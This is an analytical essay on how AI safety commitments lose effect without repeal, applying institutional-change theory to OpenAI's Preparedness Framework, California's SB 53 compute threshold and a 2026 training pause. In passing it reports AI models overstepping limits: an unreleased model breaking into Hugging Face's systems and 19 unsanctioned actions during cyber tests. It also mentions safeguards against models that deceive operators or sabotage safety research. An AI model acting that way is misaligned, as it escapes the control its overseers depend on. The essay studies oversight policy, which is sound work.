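# How AI oversight commitments lose their effect without being repealed

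## What it means for a safeguard to be in force but empty

An AI oversight commitment is a company's or government's promise or legal duty to check, limit or stop the development or use of an AI system. Some commitments stop constraining anybody long before anyone repeals them. The text stays on the website or in the statute book, but decisions are much the same as they would be without it. Political scientists have studied this process in pensions, schools and parliaments for more than twenty years, and most of their vocabulary also applies to AI.

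A February 2026 dispute over an OpenAI coding model is one example. The model's safety report, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex*, treated it as "High" capability in cybersecurity, a rating no earlier OpenAI launch had carried. At that level, the company's published safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, called for special safeguards against a model that deceives its operators, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. A watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without them, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. OpenAI answered that the safeguards apply only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods, and that this model lacked it. The company also acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous",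 and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests.

OpenAI kept the safeguard but interpreted it as not applying to the first model that outsiders expected it to cover.

A safeguard is hollowed out when it loses its practical effect while its text or institution remains in place. Whether this happened with the Codex release depends on what the disputed passage meant before February 2026, which the two sides disagree about. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and found them unambiguous. If he is right, OpenAI reinterpreted the safeguard more narrowly when following it would have meant giving something up. The safeguard has not been hollowed out if, as OpenAI holds, it was always narrower than readers supposed.

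### Repeal, breach and promises that never bound anyone

Open repeal is easier to recognise. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence", which among other things required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists the AI order in one line among 78 orders and memoranda. A later section directs two senior White House officials to review what agencies had done under the listed orders and to rescind, replace or amend it as appropriate. The revocation made clear that the order was no longer in force, when it had ended and who had ended it, so its supporters knew whose decision to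 challenge.

Plain violation is different, because the rule still binds and a regulator or court can hold the offender to it. The Midas Project says that OpenAI's Codex release broke commitments that a California statute, SB 53, had turned into legal duties, with penalties that could run into millions of dollars. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied, and the state Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Over time, though, violations can also hollow out a rule, because a rule that companies break openly for years without consequence loses its effect just as it would if they had reinterpreted it.

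Some promises never had an effect to lose. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic's review of the 2025 version of OpenAI's policy, finds it better organised than its predecessor and praises its attention to misaligned models inside the company. But the review concludes that the policy "isn't much of a commitment", because the sections on safeguards generally leave open how sure the company must be that the safeguards work. If so, those sections were weak when they were written, and later events did not weaken them. Anyone who claims that a safeguard was hollowed out therefore has to show that it once constrained its owner and later stopped doing so.

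### Who makes these commitments, and who can change them

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy for testing its most capable models and for acting when they become dangerous. The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026), a critical blog post, lists three main ones. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed with the Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind introduced its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. Each company sets its own thresholds (the levels of capability or risk at which a safeguard is supposed to apply), runs its own tests and can revise the whole document at any time. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that an internal Safety Advisory Group advises on whether safeguards are sufficient, and the company's leadership makes the final decision.

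In a joint voluntary pledge, several companies make the same promise together, usually hosted by a government. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes one that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed in September 2026 after a meeting with Trump. They promised internal controls on their models, independent audits and a board-level committee to review progress. Trump called the pledge "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it, so a company that stops keeping its promises risks little beyond embarrassment.

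Government testing institutes examine models from outside the companies. The UK AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The institute is part of a government department, so ministers can change its remit or budget without new legislation. Companies also have leverage over such institutes. The Decoder noted in April 2025 that safety evaluations in Britain and the United States were voluntary.

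Statutes are the hardest safeguards to change. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires major AI companies to publish safety frameworks covering catastrophic risks, follow them, and avoid misleading statements about their compliance. The law counts an incident as catastrophic if it causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Only the state legislature can amend it, though Congress has tried to override state AI laws.

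A strong commitment can depend on a weak one. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 asks a company to adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice", change it as needed, and neither violate it nor lie about it. The statute therefore obliges a company to follow a plan that the company itself can rewrite. An outside review covered in NPR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) concluded that the leading developers had quietly backed away from some of their safety protocols.

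### Four modes of gradual change

The terms for describing this come from a debate about the American welfare state. Around 2000 most scholars, following the political scientist Paul Pierson, held that social programmes had largely survived the attacks of conservative governments, since the programmes' structure had changed so little. Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, replied that structure was the wrong measure. Most of the formal rules had held steady while work and family life became riskier, so the same programmes covered a shrinking share of the dangers people faced. Opponents who could not abolish a popular programme could still block updates to it, change how it ran in practice or build a rival beside it. Hacker called a blocked or missing update "drift". He called a change in how a programme ran "conversion", a term borrowed from Kathleen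 Thelen, and the building of a rival "layering", borrowed from Eric Schickler.

A year later, in *Beyond Continuity*, Streeck and Thelen (2005) built a general typology from studies of the rich economies. In the introduction, they complained that scholars tended either to understate change or to treat all of it as minor adjustment. The version now in common use, from Mahoney and Thelen's *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (2010), sorts cases by whether anyone removes the old rule, whether anyone neglects it, whether its effect or the way people apply it changes, and whether anyone introduces new rules.

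In displacement, people remove the old rule and introduce a new one. Mahoney and Thelen leave blank whether the old rule is neglected or its effect changes. Displacement can happen overnight, as in a revolution, or take decades. In China, market institutions grew in competition with state-controlled ones, which eroded as more people moved to the market. When Trump revoked the 2023 AI order, he carried out only the removal half of a displacement. He asked officials to propose replacement orders within 45 days but included none in the revocation itself.

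In layering, people add new rules on top of an old one or alongside it, without removing or neglecting the old one. Mahoney and Thelen's example is a government that adds vouchers to a school system, giving parents public money that they can take to a school of their choice. The neighbourhood schools stay open under the same rules, but pupils and funds can now leave, and over the years that can undermine the local financing on which those schools depend. Mahoney and Thelen answer "no" to the question of whether layering changes the old rule's effect, yet they define layering as new rules altering how the old ones shape behaviour. The most likely explanation is that they classify changes by where they begin. Layering begins with the addition of new rules, and the old rule's effect changes later.

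Drift occurs when people neglect a rule as circumstances change, so that its effect changes even though no one has removed it or added a new one. Japan's Liberal Democratic Party, which dominated the country's postwar politics, stayed in power partly by declining to move parliamentary seats to the cities as the population urbanised. If two districts start with equal populations and one seat each, and one then triples in population, a vote there becomes worth a third of a vote in the other, although no one has redrawn the electoral map.

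Conversion also leaves the text unchanged and adds nothing to it. The people in charge still apply the rule, but in a new way or to a new end, often by exploiting an ambiguity. The YMCA began with a primarily religious mission. As society became more secular, new leaders turned it over a long period into a broad community association under the same name.

Layering and conversion require somebody to act, whereas people who gain from drift can get large changes by doing nothing, according to Galvin and Hacker (2020) in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*. This difference matters for assigning responsibility. Scholars disagree about whether drift has to be intentional. Hacker, Pierson and Thelen (2015), in *Drift and conversion*, define it as deliberately keeping a rule in place while its context shifts. Galvin and Hacker also count cases in which nobody blocks an update and policymakers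 merely lack the votes or have other priorities. The wider definition is more useful for AI, because capabilities can advance beyond what a rule was designed for within months, and outsiders can rarely establish why nobody revised it.

The four modes do not always weaken a rule. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 created an Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that was weak more or less by design, because a stronger one would not have passed. Its officials then worked with civil rights groups to bring cases to court, and judges read the law so broadly that, according to Mahoney and Thelen, it became one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world. This was also conversion, but hollowing out covers only the cases in which a rule's effect shrinks. Which mode people use depends largely on who can block a formal change and how much freedom the rule leaves to those who apply it.

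### The test of effect

Hacker urged welfare state scholars to study the outcomes that rules produce as well as the rules themselves. For an oversight commitment, this means asking whether the safeguard has changed any decisions. Reports, committees and test results do not show that it has, because an organisation can produce all of them and still decide as it would have anyway. Organisational researchers call this decoupling.

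OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 is a good test case. On 7 August the company concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have "Critical" cyber capability, the highest level in its framework. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. The largest planned run stayed on hold after that. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the framework had committed the company to pausing at this threshold, and OpenAI had never before paused development in this way.

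The slowdown can't be credited to the framework alone, because it had a second cause. Weeks earlier, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI cited both events as reasons for slowing down, and it had halted some research straight after the break-in, before it reached its conclusion about Astra. A company with no framework might have done the same. Other measures are easier to credit to the framework. OpenAI put Astra work under its strictest security requirements and extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools, and it tied both steps to the possible Critical rating. The company estimated that monitoring used computing power equal to about a fifth of that used to run the models it covers.

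OpenAI's framework probably did shape part of the Codex release. OpenAI activated its cybersecurity safeguards for that model even though, by its own account, it lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold. But the disputed safeguards against deception and sabotage changed nothing about the launch. Each safeguard therefore has to be assessed separately, since one document can contain both effective and empty ones.

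A changed decision is stronger evidence that a safeguard works than the lack of one is that it is empty. If no model has yet reached a threshold, the safeguard behind it has had no decision to change and may be perfectly sound. Even a changed decision is evidence only about the version of the rule that produced it. On the day OpenAI disclosed the training pause, it also said that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that most of the framework dates back to 2023.

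## Why actors weaken a safeguard quietly instead of repealing it

People who dislike a rule can attack it openly, or they can leave it in place and get what they want another way. According to Hacker, their choice depends on how easily they can reach their goal while the rule stays in place and how hard it would be to replace. If working within the rule is very easy, they may not challenge it even when it would be easy to change. If replacing it is very hard, they may put up with a rule that is heavily biased against them and look for ways around it. Political scientists have built a small theory on this comparison to predict when people will use displacement, layering, drift or conversion.

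### Veto points and discretion

The best-known version comes from Mahoney and Thelen, who consider two factors. The first is the ability of a rule's defenders to block a change, either at a veto point (a place in the formal decision process where someone can block it, such as the second chamber of a parliament) or by means outside that process. The second is discretion, the freedom that those applying a rule have in interpreting or enforcing it. Each can be high or low, which gives four combinations.

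Opponents are likely to replace a rule outright, which is called displacement, when vetoes are weak and the rule leaves little discretion. They cannot bend a precise rule, but others have little power to stop them from replacing it. Trump needed only a signature to revoke Biden's AI order because no other body had to agree.

When vetoes are weak and a rule leaves wide discretion in how it is applied, the expected result is conversion, in which opponents use the rule for their own ends. They then have little reason to fight over its text, and its defenders cannot stop the new use. In the early 1980s, a Socialist government in France passed the Auroux reforms to strengthen trade unions by giving workers more say in their workplaces. Employers used ambiguities in the laws to set up company-level forms of representation that competed with the unions, and the unions ended up weaker.

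If vetoes are strong and discretion is low, the likely result is layering. Defenders can protect the old rule, and its wording is too clear to reinterpret, but they often cannot stop others from adding something beside it. Social democrats across Europe stopped conservatives from dismantling public pensions but not from adding voluntary supplementary pensions, which conservatives hoped would eventually become the more important part of the system.

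In Mahoney and Thelen's account, strong vetoes and high discretion lead to drift. Defenders can block repeal and resist an openly new interpretation, because their veto covers how people apply a rule as well as what it says. But keeping a rule effective as circumstances change takes positive action, which a veto can't compel, and enforcers with enough discretion can fail to act. Mahoney and Thelen cite workplace safety in the United States, where results differed widely from one president to the next, depending on how vigorously the responsible agency enforced the same laws.

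### The dispute over when drift occurs

Mahoney and Thelen adapted their grid from Hacker's work "with modifications", and their predictions differ from those in Hacker's 2004 article in all four cells.

| Defenders' power to block change | Discretion | Mahoney and Thelen | Hacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Low | Layering | Drift |
| Strong | High | Drift | Conversion |
| Weak | Low | Displacement | Layering |
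| Weak | High | Conversion | Revision (open reform, replacement or repeal) |

Part of the disagreement is about what a veto can stop. For Mahoney and Thelen, strong defenders can block a new reading of a rule, which makes conversion difficult. Hacker sees vetoes as applying to formal changes such as new legislation, so people turn to conversion when they cannot get a law passed. His measure of discretion also includes the strength of the coalition behind a policy. American public pensions are hard to convert because detailed formulas fix the benefits and older people mobilise to defend them. Tax breaks for workplace benefits are easy to convert because employers decide whether to offer benefits, which ones, and to whom.

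The scholars also mean different things by drift. Mahoney and Thelen include lax enforcement, which requires enforcers to have some discretion. For Hacker, drift happens when a rule that can't easily be turned to new ends loses its effect as circumstances change. Rocco and Thurston (2013), in *From metaphors to measures*, are closer to Hacker, linking drift to precise rules and conversion to ambiguous ones. *Litigating Policy Drift* (2023), which quotes their phrase "plainer, less malleable language", gives an example. In 1934 the United States put a $200 tax on machine guns and short-barrelled shotguns. That was more than $4,000 in today's money, enough to keep most people from owning one. The tax was still $200 in 2023, when it was worth about 5 per cent of its original value. Its value fell without anyone reinterpreting the law, and an official who noticed had no discretion to correct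 it.

The disagreement affects how to write a safeguard. If Mahoney and Thelen are right, drafters can protect a rule from drift by tightening its wording and giving its enforcers less freedom. If both Hacker, and Rocco and Thurston, are right, tighter wording protects the rule from reinterpretation but exposes it to drift. A law that covers every AI model trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power would be hard for a company to misread, but it would miss dangerous models once developers learned to build them with less. A vaguer threshold, such as "High" capability, can keep up with the technology as long as the people applying it want it to, but they can also read it narrowly.

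The second view is more convincing if drift means that circumstances change while a rule and its application stay the same. Galvin and Hacker later used roughly this definition, which excludes changes in how people interpret the rule. Lax enforcement by a new administration is then closer to conversion, because somebody has decided to use the rule differently. Someone must therefore have a duty to update a precise threshold, while a vague one needs someone outside the company who can contest its interpretation.

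Neither grid deserves much trust as a forecast, though. *Studying Incremental Institutional Change*, van der Heijden and Kuhlmann's review of work published between 2005 and 2015, found three persistent criticisms of the theory: unclear concepts, too static a picture of the people involved, and a lack of analytical power. The criticisms about concepts and analytical power are hard to dismiss when two leading versions of the theory disagree in every cell. The grids are more useful as a checklist of who could block a change and how much discretion the text leaves.

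### Why quiet weakening is hard to trace

Both versions agree that open replacement is unlikely when a rule has strong defenders. Quiet methods also appeal to actors with unpopular aims because outsiders have trouble seeing who did what. Galvin and Hacker observe that blocking an update is generally less visible than revising a rule and harder to trace to a particular group. Repeal leaves a dated document and usually a record of who voted for it, while a blocked update may leave only a proposal that never came to a vote.

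American health insurance shows how little the beneficiaries of a weakened safeguard may have to do. In 1974 Congress passed a law to regulate employee benefits, mainly pensions. A clause that hardly anyone noticed exempted employers' self-financed health plans from state regulation. According to Hacker, companies rushed to set up such plans, which let them avoid state rules and share less of the cost of illness with other firms. After that they only had to keep Congress from revising the clause, which was fairly easy because they had strong lobbyists, the issue was complicated and American legislation is hard to pass. The states kept their authority over ordinary health insurance, but that authority covered fewer workers as employers switched to the exempt plans.

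Critics of a repeal can point to the protection that people have lost, while critics of a missing update have to argue that updating the rule would have changed the outcome. Opponents can argue that an update wasn't feasible, that it wouldn't have worked or that the harm had another cause. Galvin and Hacker conclude that voters seldom start campaigns against drift, which leaves the task to politicians and organised groups with the time and expertise to make such a case.

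Researchers also struggle to see inaction, so demonstrating policy drift requires strong evidence, as Waddan, Béland and Rocco (2016) warn in *Reassessing Policy Drift*. According to *Litigating Policy Drift*, claimants in court struggle to identify an injury, and policymakers can plausibly deny having done anything on purpose. Lawmakers who fear lawsuits therefore have a reason to write rigid thresholds from the start.

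Control over timing helps too. Capoccia, in *When do institutions “bite”?*, argues that people who control when a reform is considered can delay it until public interest has faded and its supporters find it harder to hold a coalition together. A legislature's leaders may have this power over some bills, while a company has it over every revision of its own safety policy.

None of this shows that anyone meant to weaken a neglected rule. Hacker accepts that some drift is wholly inadvertent, and Mahoney and Thelen note that change can be a by-product of a struggle even when no party wanted it. Capoccia criticizes the two grids for tacitly assuming deliberate strategies by powerful elites. He is right, and the same caution applies to AI safeguards. An outdated threshold is weak evidence of intent, much weaker than a decision to reject a proposed update.

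### Does the theory fit private companies?

Most of the evidence for this theory comes from legislatures, public agencies and welfare programmes. In *Historical Institutionalism in Rationalist and Sociological Perspective*, a chapter in the same volume as Mahoney and Thelen's, Hall cautioned that nobody yet knew whether legislatures, firms and universities change in similar enough ways for one model to cover them all.

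Unlike a legislature, a company can rewrite its own policy whenever it likes. No second chamber has to agree, and as Hall points out, people at the top of a firm's hierarchy have more leverage than those below. If vetoes in companies are this weak, Mahoney and Thelen's grid implies that leaders will replace precise commitments and reinterpret vague ones. Hacker's grid implies that they will add new rules beside the precise commitments and openly revise the vague ones. Neither grid implies much deliberate drift, since leaders who want a different rule can write one.

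Safeguards can still drift through neglect, because managers have other priorities and may also be unsure how a new rule would affect them. Hall borrows political scientist Kenneth Shepsle's argument that legislators who cannot predict how new procedures will affect them on later issues often prefer to keep the old ones. A company that doesn't know which of its future models would cross a revised threshold has a similar reason to keep the existing text.

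But companies also answer to people outside the formal decision process, and Mahoney and Thelen's definition of a veto is wide enough to include them. The most familiar constraint is reputation, since customers, journalists and governments can make it embarrassing to withdraw a safety promise. They can only react to what they notice, however, so reputation protects the published text much better than it protects the way a company applies it.

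Employees are better placed to notice, since they may know that a test has become a formality or that managers have begun to read a threshold differently. They can object, resign or tell a reporter, but they have difficulty acting together. Hall observes that workers often find this harder than the employers they negotiate with. He also notes that when two sides bargain over a change, the side that would lose less if the change fell through has more power. By that logic, managers in a hurry to release a model are in a weaker position against a few researchers whom they need and who could easily work elsewhere, but not against staff who are easy to replace.

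It is less clear that investors act as a veto at all. A safeguard that delays a profitable model costs them money, but an accident or scandal could cost them more. They could therefore press to weaken the safeguard or to keep it, and it would be a mistake to count them among its defenders without evidence that they had resisted weakening it.

Legal liability has nearly the opposite effect to reputation. If a law obliges a company to follow its own published policy, departing from that policy becomes a legal risk even if the public has not noticed, while rewriting it beforehand may not. California's SB 53 works roughly this way. A company can also write a policy that permits weakening from the start, for example with a competitor clause that lets it lower its safeguards if rivals do not match them.

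With these informal vetoes included, the prediction depends on which of them is strongest. A company is more likely to leave its written promises unchanged and weaken them in practice if it fears bad publicity more than lawsuits, and more likely to change the text if it fears lawsuits more.

The dispute over OpenAI's Codex model shows how hard it is to test such predictions. Critics say the company gave an existing safeguard a narrower reading, and the company itself called the wording ambiguous, so discretion was high. If the critics are right, an analyst who rates the vetoes at OpenAI as weak will see the case as confirming Mahoney and Thelen, who expect conversion when vetoes are weak and discretion is high, while one who rates them as strong will see it as confirming Hacker. To learn anything from such a case, researchers would have to rate the vetoes before they knew what the company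 did.

### A cost comparison

Hacker's two questions can be turned into a simple decision rule. It is an illustration and does not describe how any particular company decides. Someone who wants to weaken a safeguard does so quietly when

R > Q + p × P

where R is the cost of open repeal, Q is the direct cost of quiet weakening, p is the chance of exposure and P is the penalty if exposure happens.

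In an invented example, open repeal would cost a company $10 million in lost customers, departing staff and political trouble. Quiet weakening would cost $2 million in legal advice and internal argument, with a 20 per cent chance of being exposed, which would cost another $20 million. The expected cost of quiet weakening is therefore 2 + 0.2 × 20, or $6 million, $4 million less than open repeal. The company would prefer repeal only if the chance of exposure rose above 40 per cent.

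Exposure here means that someone notices the change and convinces others that it weakens the safeguard. A 20 per cent chance of exposure might combine a 50 per cent chance that someone notices with a 40 per cent chance that others believe them. Ambiguous wording makes the accuser less likely to be believed, because the company can reply that it always meant the narrower reading. If clearer wording doubled the chance of being believed to 80 per cent, the overall chance of exposure would rise to 40 per cent, and quiet weakening would carry the same expected penalty as open repeal, even with no more people watching.

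Now suppose a new law adds $40 million to the penalty for companies that breach their own safety policies. To see the law's full effect, the comparison also needs to include the option of keeping the safeguard. Say this costs $8 million in delays and extra testing.

| Expected cost, in millions of dollars (invented) | Keep the safeguard | Weaken it quietly | Repeal it openly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the law | 8 | 6 | 10 |
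| With the law | 8 | 14 | 10 |

Without the law, the company weakens the safeguard quietly, but the law makes keeping it the cheapest choice. If keeping it cost $12 million instead of $8 million, the company would repeal it openly under the law. The public would know and could object, but the safeguard would be gone. If the law added only $1 million to the penalty, quiet weakening would cost $6.2 million and remain the cheapest choice, so the company would still weaken the safeguard quietly.

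The rule applies only when somebody is making a choice, so it cannot explain drift that nobody intended. It also treats the costs as fixed, although quiet weakening can reduce the cost of repeal. Hacker expected drift, conversion and layering to make later formal change easier if they undermined the coalition behind a policy. In the example without the law, the employees who cared most about the safeguard might leave after a few years in which it had no effect. If that cut the cost of open repeal from $10 million to $1 million, the company would have little reason to keep even the text, and any repeal would come several years after the safeguard had stopped working.

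## Drift: the rule stays the same while AI changes around it

Drift takes more than a missed update. A rule that has merely grown old has not drifted if it still does the same work.

Galvin and Hacker list the signs of drift that researchers look for. The rule's effect must depend on circumstances, and the rule must not update automatically, as a pension does when the law ties it to inflation. A realistic revision must have been available, and the change in effect must be measurable over a reasonable period. They also point out that drift can widen a rule's reach. American disability insurance expanded under rules that Congress changed only slightly. The usual worry about AI oversight is that rules will come to cover less, but California's AI law contains one fixed number that may cover fewer cases over time and another that will probably cover more.

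### American labour law since 1935

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935, usually called the Wagner Act, is still the main American law on dealings between unions and private employers. Congress wrote it for the industrial economy of the New Deal. A union that won majority support in a workplace became the sole representative of everyone there and bargained with that one employer. Penalties for employers who interfered in union elections were negligible, and the Act left out farmworkers. Congress has revised it only twice, last in 1959.

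Meanwhile the economy changed. Bargaining with a single employer suits a large factory with a settled workforce better than it suits temporary staff, taxi drivers or fast-food workers, whom unions find hard to organise. Unions repeatedly asked Congress to update the Act, but reform bills failed in 1978 and 2009. In 1992 and 1994, Senate filibusters, which let a minority prevent a vote, blocked bills that had majority support in both houses. Legislators who sided with business didn't need to repeal the Act, because leaving it unchanged served employers well enough.

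Unions represented about a third of American workers at their peak in the 1940s. By 2018 only 6.4 per cent of private-sector workers belonged to one, although the Act meant to support collective bargaining was still in force. The lack of updates to the Act can't explain all of that fall. Factory employment shrank for reasons that had little to do with labour law. The Supreme Court and the National Labor Relations Board also issued rulings that gave employers more freedom, which is closer to conversion than to drift. But Galvin and Hacker find that none of those rulings altered the Act's basic structure.

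The old Act had lost much of its effect but kept enough legal force to stop states from replacing it. The Supreme Court has long held that it bars states from regulating anything even "arguably" within its scope. A state that wanted different rules for unions could write them only for people the Act left out, such as public employees, domestic workers and farmworkers. Congress's attempts to override state AI laws carry a similar risk. If a national AI statute barred state rules and then went decades without revision, its critics could not turn to the states for better rules.

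Workers' advocates looked for ways around the Act. They won a growing body of state employment laws, which give individual workers rights over pay and conditions instead of helping them bargain as a group. The main union federation, the AFL-CIO, built an affiliate, Working America, with more than three million members who pay no dues. The Service Employees International Union organised and funded the Fight for $15, a wage campaign among mostly non-union workers. New groups outside the unions, sometimes called "alt-labor", advocated for immigrants, day labourers and others the unions had not reached.

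These workarounds caused new problems. Many union contracts send grievances to private arbitration, which can deprive members of rights they would have under state law. Some economists argue that employment laws weaken the incentive to join a union, because workers get part of what a union would win for them without joining. The new groups and the old unions also compete for limited money. And since employment laws don't help workers to organise, the people who benefit from those laws have been unable to defend them against opponents. Galvin and Hacker expect the drift to continue unless a more left-leaning Democratic Party wins a substantial national majority.

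All this took decades, and Galvin and Hacker warn that people may recognise drift only once it is well advanced and those who benefit from it have become hard to dislodge. The same sequence could happen much faster in AI.

### Computing power as a stand-in for danger

California's SB 53 uses the amount of computation in training to decide which AI models are advanced enough to regulate. According to *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the California Department of Technology's web page about its review of the law, a "frontier model" is a foundation model (a large general-purpose model that people can adapt to many tasks) whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by moving work from one stage to another.

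The definition leaves out the computing power that a model uses when it answers questions, which matters more than it once did. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the *International AI Safety Report* that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, such as letting a model use more computing power while it works out an answer.

The EU AI Act sets its threshold at a tenth of California's. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and this classification brings extra duties for the model's provider.

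When a law uses a computing power threshold, a developer can usually work out before training whether the law will apply, and the answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of how dangerous the model is. But computing power is only a stand-in for what a model can do, and the relation between the two keeps changing.

When SB 53 was new, lawyers expected its threshold of 10²⁶ training operations to cover more and more models. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warned of "scope creep" because computing technology was advancing quickly and investment was still growing. Fourteen months later, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published evidence pointing the other way in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which included company data on how its models had improved. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares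 Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that set performance records. Kaplan attributed this to rapid progress in algorithms.

The figure seems to match the law's way of counting. In a forum discussion of the disclosure, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) noted a later clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" still allows for Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more.

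If the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, a capability that takes C operations today will take C / gᵗ operations after t years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated the gain at about sixfold a year. The result depends heavily on this rate, but at sixfold a year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations now will take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and will also fall below the European threshold after about 15 months.

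| Yearly efficiency gain | Operations needed after one year | Operations needed after two years | Time until 10²⁵ operations are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | about 25 months |
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | about 15 months |
| Tenfold | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 12 months |

An average rate may not hold for the capabilities that worry regulators most. Nesov supposed that Fable 5, a powerful model that Anthropic released in June 2026, took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and that the year's new methods cut the requirement to a third. Matching Fable 5 would then take 10²⁶ operations, right at California's line. If they cut it to a sixth, a rival could match the model with half that many operations and not come under the law. Both inputs are guesses, but the example shows how much the line's usefulness depends on the size of the efficiency gain, which nobody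 knows precisely.

Whether efficiency gains bring a model under the threshold depends on how the developer uses them. After a sixfold gain, a company that uses as much computing power as before to build a much better model stays above the threshold, but one that builds an equally good model with a sixth of the computing power may fall below it. Orrick's prediction assumed that rising investment would outweigh efficiency gains, and for some developers it still may. Anthropic seems to have improved its models while keeping many of them under the threshold.

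### Which models fall outside the law

SB 53 places its duties on developers, but the computing-power line determines which developers and models the law covers. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it trains, or starts to train, a model above the line. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, most of the duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, those with revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish a safety framework, but that framework applies to their frontier models, according to the California Legislature's summary of the bill.

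A developer whose models all stay below 10²⁶ operations therefore has no obligations under these provisions, however capable the models are. A large developer with one model above that threshold has to publish a framework, but the framework need not cover the models below it. If Mythos or Fable exceeds the threshold, Anthropic would have to publish a framework but could leave out most of the models it released in 2026.

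The revenue test is likely to drift the other way. The $500 million threshold is fixed, so as prices rise it will gradually cover companies that are smaller in real terms.

It is harder to say whether SB 53 has already lost some of its effect. Anthropic can voluntarily apply its framework to smaller models, but it would have no legal duty to keep doing so. Proving drift would also require a comparison with 2025, when the legislature set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. If few leading models exceeded it then, the threshold was too high from the start and its coverage has not shrunk. The law has also been in force for less than a year. For now, the evidence of a mismatch between the threshold and frontier models is clearer than the evidence of drift.

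Outsiders can't easily settle the question, because training figures are mostly private. Before the disclosure, Nesov, a well-informed observer, had estimated that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Afterwards he thought several of them were probably under 10²⁶, the legal threshold. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act put duties only on model developers. SB 1047, an earlier California bill, would also have put duties on auditors and on companies that provide computing power. Those companies could have given regulators a second source for a developer's figures.

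### A review that can only recommend

SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to assess, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether the law's definitions still fit the technology. The department must consider, among other things, whether a developer can tell in advance if the law applies to it and whether outsiders can check the answer. It then sends recommendations to the legislature, which doesn't have to act on them. The department accepted public comments for the first review only until 1 June 2026, six months before Kaplan's disclosure, but it can still look at newer evidence itself.

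Even if the legislature acts on the first report immediately, a bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect on 1 January 2028, two years after SB 53 did. With sixfold yearly gains in efficiency, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations at the start of those two years would take 2.8 × 10²⁴ by the end, a thirty-sixth as much. To keep covering the same capability, the legislature would have to lower the compute threshold by that much, then lower it again soon afterwards.

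Earlier drafts made updating easier. According to a September 2025 California Assembly committee analysis, amendments removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation and substituted the yearly advisory report. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have gone further by letting a state agency reset the computing threshold by regulation and raising the bill's dollar amounts with inflation every year.

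There is a reasonable case for leaving the decision with the legislature. The line determines who faces legal penalties, and an official with the power to lower it might also have the power to raise it. A regulator under pressure from industry could then weaken the law with a technical amendment that few people would notice. But relying on the legislature delays updates, which is a serious drawback when the technology changes this fast.

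The EU's threshold is more flexible. The European Commission can amend it through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the member states can block. The Commission can also decide that a particular model below the threshold poses systemic risk. Drift is avoidable if the Commission uses these powers.

Nobody has yet blocked an update in California. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) sets out recommendations, published in November, for baseline standards that the state would write and all AI companies would have to follow, with independent testing throughout training and deployment. Much less would depend on the 10²⁶ threshold if legislators adopted these recommendations. If they instead set them aside and left the definition unchanged, the case would look more like the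 Wagner Act.

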